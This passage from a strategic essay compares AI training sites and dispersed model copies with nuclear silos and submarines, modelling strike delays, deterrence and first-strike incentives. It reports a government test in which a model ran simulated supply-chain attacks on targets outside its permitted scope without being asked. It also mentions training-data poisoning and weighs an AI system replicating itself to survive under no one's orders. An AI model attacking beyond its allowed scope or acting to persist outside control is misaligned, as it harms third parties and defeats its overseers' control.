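Funding is even less certain. Private companies pay for most new data centres, and they might stop after losing several to missiles. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, already described trillions of dollars of such investment as exposed to security risks after the strikes in the Gulf. The paper presenting the strike model acknowledges that an attack would discourage investors and insurers, but assumes that a government would be determined to pay whatever is needed to keep to the original schedule.

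A modest loss of investment would lengthen the delay more than the author's results suggest. If compute doubled each year after the attack instead of tripling, a single wave of strikes would delay the project in the table by almost a year rather than three months. A government might well replace the money, since one that considers AI worth fighting over would probably consider it worth funding, but it would also be paying for a war.

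### How far better methods make up for lost chips

In the table, an attack on both data centres and chip plants leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Better methods shorten the resulting delay. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If chips triple each year and methods don't improve, a tenfold loss of compute delays development by about 25 months. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold and the delay is about 13 months. If methods improve sixtyfold a year, the delay is about five months.

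This assumes that methods keep improving at the same speed after most of the chips are gone. Researchers need compute to test ideas, but they disagree about how much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the input that produces new methods. On that view, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The paper supports this approach by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, but that comparison shows how compute relates to performance within a family and is only indirect evidence of how researchers find new methods.

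*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and the compute used to develop them, then counted how many would still have been possible under various compute limits. It concluded that limits alone would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically. This method may understate the effect of an attack, because a successful technique usually follows many failed experiments, and a developer with few chips can run fewer of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how much algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute as an open question.

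Gan takes a middle position, assuming that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed, and losing 90 per cent of it leaves 32 per cent of the speed. Gan considers a developer that spends half its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and the rest on customers. If it lost 90 per cent of its compute and moved all the remaining customer compute to capability research, that research would run at about 44 per cent of its former speed.

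The same assumption helps to explain why late attacks cause such short delays. In Gan's scenario, a developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second only three, because better models speed up the research. An attack at that halfway point that permanently removed 90 per cent of the compute would stretch the last three months to roughly ten, or to seven or eight if the developer moved the compute serving its customers to research.

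The strike model's three-year limit depends on a similar feedback between AI and research. If AI systems speed up research much less than the model assumes, a late attack would delay AI development for longer. But superintelligence would also be further away, so the attacker would have less reason to strike.

### Weights and methods that survive

A developer whose data centres are destroyed keeps what it has already learned. If a copy of its best model survives, the developer can use it to design experiments, write software and produce training data for a successor. Its researchers also remember which methods worked and which failed, and published methods are available to everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point against MAIM that it's hard to see how strikes would stop the advances that don't depend on large clusters in particular places.

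Even a surprise attack may come too late. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considers agreements that countries would enforce by destroying a cheater's compute. If the others took several days to detect the violation, the cheater could move its weights and best algorithmic ideas out just before the strikes. It would then start the race to rebuild with a decisive advantage over countries that had kept the agreement.

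The attacker does destroy whatever exists only at the target, which could include unreleased models, records of recent experiments, and the newest weights if the developer kept them in one guarded building. An attacker worried mainly about falling behind might prefer to steal those weights. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested counting theft as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals, and the thief also gets a working model.

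## Whether the comparison with silos and submarines holds

An attack on a country's training sites can delay its next model by months or years while copies of its latest one keep working elsewhere. For the comparison with nuclear forces to hold, the training sites would also have to matter in the way that silos do, and the copies would have to serve the same purpose as submarines.

### Seven properties compared

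The table compares a large training site with a missile silo, and a dispersed server with a missile submarine. The server is an eight-chip machine that can run Kimi K3.

| Property | Silo | Training site | Submarine | Scattered server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location known | Yes | Yes, from satellite images and permits | Not on patrol | Often, from sales or company records |
| Mobility | None | None | Constant | Files move in hours, machines rarely |
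| Concealment | None | Nearly impossible at hundreds of megawatts | Deep water | Looks like any other server room |
| Hardening | Up to 2,000 pounds per square inch | Little | Little, once found | None |
| Cost of one more | Tens of millions of dollars or more | About $24 billion per gigawatt | Billions of dollars | About $320,000, or the price of a drive if the server already exists |
| Replacement time | Years | Many months, or years with a new grid connection | 11 years for the first Columbia-class boat | Hours with a spare server, months without |
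| Power and communications | Backup power on site, needs a launch order | Hundreds of megawatts at all times | Own reactor, needs a launch order | About 14 kilowatts, needs a network for most work |

Silos and training sites share the first three properties. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes frontier data centres as drawing power and water at fixed locations with known addresses. But an attacker needed an accurate nuclear warhead to destroy a silo in the 1980s, while a few drones were enough to stop a data centre in 2026. Training sites are more like the unsheltered bomber bases that worried Wohlstetter in 1958.

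Owners could try to bury their training sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long. A site that takes 18 months to build above ground would take 4.5 to 7.5 years underground. By then, its chips would be several generations old or its owner's rivals would be far ahead.

The comparison between scattered servers and submarines is weaker. A submarine survives because nobody outside its own navy knows where it is. A server stays in one room, and the seller of its chips knows who bought them, but an attacker may not know whether it holds a copy of the model. An American plan of the late 1970s relied on the same kind of uncertainty to protect missiles. Crews would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. This approach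 suits model files better than missiles because the defender can put a real copy on every server.

The cost of adding a target depends on whether the defender has to buy a new server. At the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, an eight-chip server costs about $320,000. A long-range drone costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker who knows the server's address has roughly the ten-to-one advantage that Wohlstetter calculated for missiles against bomber bases. But if the server already exists and does other work, the defender can add a target for the price of a 2-terabyte drive, and the attacker has to pay far more than the defender for each copy of the model destroyed.

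Wohlstetter also conceded that an enemy who must attack many political entities faces a more serious decision. The same could be true of an enemy who must attack universities and hospitals. But a government that kept military copies in a hospital's server room would make the hospital a target, and might struggle to find willing hospitals.

Servers' greatest advantage over submarines is that they are quicker to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first submarine in the new American Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A country that lost a server room could load the model on a spare machine the same day.

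The submarine has the advantage in power and communications. It generates its own electricity and can stay under water for months, whereas a server on a backup generator stops when the diesel runs out. The server can answer questions typed in the same room without an outside connection, but most military uses of a model need data from elsewhere and a way to send the result.

Submarines also fail more independently than copies of a model, which all have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Research cited in a Help Net Security article found that a nearly constant number of poisoned training examples can corrupt a language model, however large the training set. An opponent that managed this before training finished would sabotage every copy, and the defender would spread the fault to each new site by dispersing them.

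### Why a training site is closer to a factory

A training site is more like an enrichment plant, which produces uranium for future bombs, or the factory that assembles them, than a silo, which holds a finished weapon. An attack on silos reduces the number of warheads the enemy can immediately fire back, whereas an attack on a training site prevents a future model from being built but leaves existing models as capable as before.

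The difference changes the time pressure on both sides. A government that detects incoming missiles can launch its own from their silos within minutes, before losing them. Nuclear planners worried a great deal about this temptation to "use it or lose it". The owner of a half-finished training run has nothing to launch, and its most useful response to a warning is to copy the latest checkpoint elsewhere, which threatens nobody immediately.

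Some researchers who have closely studied attacks on AI projects also compare them with attacks on factories. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which they say works by preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear development, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already drawn a parallel with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Neither MAIM nor a Stuxnet-style attack needs a second-strike force, because the attacker is trying to stop a project, not answer an attack.

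*AI Sovereignty*, by Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle, offers a comparison that fits better still, likening training to designing and prototyping a new combat aircraft and inference to flying it in daily operations. Losing a factory limits how many units of a weapon a country can make. A training site produces one set of files, and the number of working copies depends on inference chips that may be anywhere, so losing the site limits quality, as losing a design bureau would. Clancy and Naugle add that a country that can buy aircraft but not design them stays dependent on its supplier. A country that had lost its training sites could be in that position with AI, running its own ageing model or whatever open-weight models foreign companies chose to publish.

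### What the silo comparison gets right

The best defence of the silo comparison is that large sites run finished models for customers as well as training new ones. In the earlier example of a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the ten largest sites held 90 per cent of its capacity. An attack on those sites would destroy most of the country's capacity for AI work that day. The silo comparison fits that part of the damage, since the attacker is removing forces already in use.

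In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle note that Cold War planners kept target lists of aircraft, airfields, nuclear silos and the facilities that served them. They think it plausible that states will target the data centres that train and serve military AI in the same way. A gigawatt campus may resemble an airfield with a design bureau next door more closely than it resembles a silo or a factory alone.

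Hendrycks and colleagues use the comparison to argue that data centres should be built far from large cities, as the superpowers' silos were, to keep civilians out of the way if a rival attacked. This is sensible advice, but it would apply equally to other likely targets, such as munitions factories. Developers have not followed it consistently, since Colossus 2 is in Memphis and one of Microsoft's largest sites is in Atlanta.

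The silo comparison fails here because MAIM relies on rivals remaining able to attack each other's data centres. Cold War governments regarded a vulnerable silo as a problem to solve. Under MAIM, the vulnerability of data centres keeps each side from racing, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Data centres then have the role that cities had in mutual assured destruction. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, which kept American and Soviet cities open to retaliation, and each government knew what it would lose by starting a war.

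The comparison with silos is therefore accurate about how an attacker would find and hit a training site, and about the finished models running there. It is misleading about the training itself, because a country that loses it loses its next model but can still use its previous one.

### Surviving copies and the six hurdles

A submarine's missiles must clear all of Wohlstetter's hurdles to deter anyone. Copies of a model do well at the second, survival, but much less well at the others.

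Keeping copies in peacetime costs little. But Wohlstetter warned that forces that survive by extremely decentralising control raise the risk of accidents, which leads to political trouble over a long peace. If a government gave a thousand server rooms the tools and authority to attack a foreign power grid, any one of them could start a war through a mistake or a stolen password. But the server rooms would be useless once the capital was cut off if only the capital could authorise an attack.

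The decision to retaliate is the third hurdle. Someone has to know that an attack has happened, identify the attacker and get an order to the surviving machines. In peacetime a server is easier to reach than a submarine because it is on an ordinary network, but an attack on data centres would probably damage that network too. Encrypted copies also need a key. Wohlstetter observed that leaders take longer to decide to fire a missile than to send out a bomber, because they can't call a missile back, and that several governments deciding jointly find it harder still. Both problems would affect a cyber attack from copies in an allied country. The retaliating governments could not be sure of stopping malicious software once it had spread.

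To clear the fourth hurdle, a missile needs fuel, whereas a copy of a model needs a route into the opponent's systems. A country that has just attacked would expect retaliation and could cut its international network connections. The defender could prepare routes by breaking into the opponent's networks in peacetime, but it would have to keep renewing that access as the opponent found and closed the gaps.

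The defenders at the fifth hurdle may have better AI than the attackers. If only one side has lost its training sites, it must rely on the models it had on the day of the attack while the other side keeps improving its own. Each month, the surviving copies become less likely to get past defences that newer models have checked.

Even a successful intrusion may do only temporary damage, because the target's operators can restore backups, replace equipment or switch to manual control. Yandex brought all its services back within three weeks of drone strikes on its buildings. Governments can shelter people against a nuclear attack to some extent, but they can't restore a destroyed city the way operators restore a computer system.

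Suppose, using invented figures, that the copies are certain to clear the first hurdle, have a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and have a 60 per cent chance at each of the other four. The chance of successful retaliation is then 0.99 × 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. It would still be about 13 per cent if every copy survived, so further dispersal would add almost nothing. More copies would not help much either, because a thousand identical copies trying the same method are close to one attempt, and one software update could stop them all.

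### What retaliation by AI could be

Cyber attack is the usual candidate because a model can carry it out through a network connection alone. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. Astra completed a simulated attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

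The test took place in simulation, so it doesn't show how much damage Astra could do to a defended country, but it does show rapid improvement. Nobody had asked Astra for the attack, and the targets were outside its permitted scope, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model for retaliation. A government threatening to retaliate wants to choose what it hits, to avoid harming neutral countries and to have something left to threaten.

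A surviving model could help with other kinds of retaliation by analysing intelligence, writing drone software or planning operations. But the drones or missiles would do the damage, and the country would have them even without the model. For example, after Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, Ukraine sent drones against Yandex and did not need any surviving Ukrainian server to do so.

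American policy proposals also rely on the ordinary powers of a state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls the lack of an AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It suggests credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. These responses do not depend on which machines survive. The plan would have a detailed, largely classified internal framework and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

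A nuclear force is harder to match because even a small remnant can do enormous damage. IAPS points out that an attacker would struggle to disable nuclear forces completely, since their command systems are isolated from other networks and dozens of warheads would probably survive. Those warheads could destroy dozens of cities, while dozens of surviving servers could run perhaps a few thousand agents, which would be useful for administration or engineering but would have no comparable effect on an enemy.

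### States, companies and AI systems acting for themselves

A state can make its own copy of a model part of its armed forces. The government can decide in advance who may order its use, train people to operate it, and tell opponents roughly what to expect. It can also keep the copy in a guarded building with its own power supply. If surviving AI ever becomes a second-strike force, it will probably be a state-owned copy like this, though the state's other weapons may make it unnecessary.

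A company has no lawful authority to attack another country. Its directors answer to shareholders, its engineers might refuse, and its main interest after an attack is to get its customers back online. A government could take over the company's copies, as Russia arranged to do with data-centre capacity, but the order to retaliate would then come from the government. Until that happens, the company's surviving copies deter by what strategists call denial, which makes an attack achieve less, rather than by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker. If customers barely notice the loss of two data centres, an attacker has less reason to hit them. MiroHost's reserve capacity abroad limited the effect on its customers in this way, though it didn't prevent the strike on Kyiv.

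A third case would be an AI system that acted for itself, under no one's orders. Evidence on self-replication comes mainly from controlled tests, which are much easier than surviving on networks whose owners want to remove the system. Even a system that could survive there would make a poor deterrent. Deterrence works only if the opponent believes it will be safe if it holds back, and no government could promise restraint on behalf of software it didn't control. Nor could a government negotiate an end to the system's attack. The system would endanger its former owner as well as the opponent.

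### Whether uncertain damage deters

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyber attacks it might answer with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja are defending MAIM's loosely defined red lines, but the same argument might seem to support a vague threat of retaliation by AI.

The effects of a nuclear weapon are well known, and the only uncertainty is when the United States would use one, whereas the damage from retaliation by surviving AI models is uncertain and could be close to nothing. Wohlstetter criticised commentators who trusted uncertainty to deter by itself. He wrote that an attacker chooses the time and the method, and may know much more than the defender about how well the attack will work. In the AI case, an attacker could also study the defender's known models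 and repair its own systems before striking.

The defender can't easily remove the doubt. Nuclear tests made a state's threat more believable without using it up, but demonstrating a cyber attack in public shows the opponent which flaw to fix.

Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison of risks. A government may launch a dangerous strike if it expects to lose more by holding back. Suppose that an attacker values the destruction of a rival's training sites at 50, in arbitrary units, and expects a 10 per cent chance that surviving AI does damage of 200 and a 90 per cent chance that it does damage of 5. The expected damage is 24.5, so the attacker goes ahead unless it gives extra weight to the worst outcome. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the rival answers with nuclear weapons that do damage of 10,000, the expected damage is over 1,000. Retaliation by AI might add to a country's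 deterrent, but it looks too weak to be the whole of it.

### When dispersal makes an early strike more attractive

Copies of a model can affect a crisis even if they never retaliate, because they change what an attacker gains by waiting. Suppose that a developer is six months from finishing a model, and that a strike on the training site would leave it with a site a quarter of the size. Each remaining month of work would then take four. If the strike comes at the end of month t, the delays are:

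with checkpoints stored elsewhere: 3 × (6 − t) months

with all copies at the site: 18 + t months

In the second case the developer has to start again, and a complete run takes 24 months at the smaller site.

| Strike at the end of | Delay, copies elsewhere | Delay, all copies at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 15 months | 19 months |
| Month 3 | 9 months | 21 months |
| Month 5 | 3 months | 23 months |
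| Month 6, with the model finished | none for this model | 24 months |

The longer delays are overestimates, because the developer would build a new site in the meantime, but the two columns still move in opposite directions. If every copy is at the training site, a rival loses nothing by waiting and can strike on the last day. If copies are stored elsewhere, the rival gains most by striking at the start of the run, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

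Knowledge matters because the rival may be afraid of nothing. MIRI notes that proposals to stop a dangerous project by force assume a stage of progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt in time. Suppose that the rival sees an even chance that the model will give its owner a decisive advantage, and counts that loss as 100. Striking costs the rival 40 in lost trade, retaliation and risk of war, and it removes the threat if it comes in time. The rival will find out whether the model is dangerous only when the run is finished. Its expected losses are:

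| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 40 |
| Wait, if the weights stay at the site, and strike only if the model proves dangerous | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Wait, if the weights scatter as soon as the run ends | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

If the finished weights stay in one place, the rival does best to wait, and half the time it never has to strike. If it expects the weights to be dispersed at once, waiting is worse than striking. In that case, it prefers to strike whenever it puts the chance of danger above 40 per cent. The developer, fearing an early strike, copies its checkpoints sooner and more widely, which shortens the time in which a strike would be useful and gives the rival another reason to hurry.

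Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could turn into a spiral, in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Poor information makes the mistake more likely. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was about to win the race, when it was actually preparing a national cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have months or longer to respond. But they also expect weak AI powers such as Russia to consider outright preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Widely scattered weights would remove the option of disrupting them.

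The danger of AI itself doesn't necessarily restrain either side. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which an accident would ruin both countries. A simplified version shows the main result. Let p be the chance that the first system deployed causes a disaster costing each side D, and let V and S be what the winner and the loser gain otherwise. If a country expects its rival to deploy anyway, then:

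deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD

waiting is worth (1 − p)S − pD

The difference is (1 − p)(V − S). D cancels out, so a worse disaster gives neither side a reason to slow down. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries cooperate if the disaster would do more harm than the first mover's advantage is worth. That model covers the choice before a race has started.

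A strike changes the calculation because it can delay deployment instead of bringing it forward. The rival avoids pD during the delay, so D affects the decision again, and a larger D makes a strike more attractive. If the two models are combined in this way, fear of an AI disaster adds to the pressure to attack before the weights are dispersed, without slowing the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result with a series of games between the United States and China. In a single round, mutual sabotage is the likely outcome even though both countries would grow faster if they cooperated, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. However, Root also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

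### When survivable copies calm a crisis

An unfinished model that a rival fears can increase the pressure to attack first, but copies of models already in use can reduce it, for the same reason submarines did. A country whose forces will survive an attack can wait for better information, and its opponent gains less by attacking.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* gives a simple way to measure this. Let D1 be the damage that the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, and D2 the damage it could do after absorbing a Soviet first strike. The Soviet Union would suffer D2 if it struck first and D1 if it let the United States do so, which makes the difference the Soviet penalty for waiting. If d1 and d2 are the damage that the Soviet Union could do to the United States by striking first and second, d1 − d2 is the American penalty, and:

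instability = (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2)

For AI, the four quantities could be the military work that each side's models can do before and after an attack. Suppose both countries keep their chips in a few large sites, and each can do 100 units of work before an attack and 10 after it. Each side's penalty for waiting is then 90, and the instability is 90 × 90, or 8,100. If both scatter enough machines to keep 80 units, it falls to 20 × 20, or 400. If only one does, it is 20 × 90, or 1,800. One weakness of the measure is that it falls to zero when either side has no penalty for waiting, even though the other may still be afraid. But it shows why a country might scatter its finished models. If striking first would spare a rival little damage, the rival has less reason to strike in a panic.

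History gives some support to this view. The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the nuclear balance was less delicate than Wohlstetter feared, mainly because the United States deployed silo-based Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles from 1960 onwards and could then retaliate after any Soviet attack. This security was partly temporary because Soviet missiles later became accurate enough to threaten the silos, though the submarines remained hard to target.

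In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the same history. They recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it, and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster during the transition to advanced AI whether or not the United States wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

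Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They think that a hardened and secretive race would invite panic, and that rivals are safer if they can see and reach each other's projects. The two sides are partly discussing different things, finished models and training sites. Dispersing finished models protects what a country already has but leaves its training sites as exposed as before. Hardening or hiding the training sites removes the threat MAIM depends on. A country could disperse its models without hardening or hiding its training sites, although a rival might find it hard to tell whether new server rooms were for inference or for the small-node training that Covenant-72B demonstrated.

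The earlier example shows both effects. If surviving copies of the developer's previous model would add 20 to the rival's losses from a strike, the rival would lose 60 by striking now. It expects to lose only 50 by waiting, so it waits, even if the new weights will scatter. If it sees a 70 per cent chance of danger, it expects to lose 70 by waiting, so it strikes anyway. Copies of an old model can deter a rival that is moderately worried about a new one, but not one that is nearly certain of defeat.

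The loss of 20 assumes that the old copies could do real harm, and it is small compared with the harm a nuclear power could add. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If both countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a rival with a better model has not yet won, and neither side has to settle the contest before a training run ends. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that the ability to retaliate may not last. If advanced AI speeds up research into ways of defeating submarines and missiles, a navy that needs 11 years to build its first new submarine may be unable to respond in time. A government that believed this would count the loss from a rival's finished model as far more than 100, and would have more reason to attack the training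 site early.
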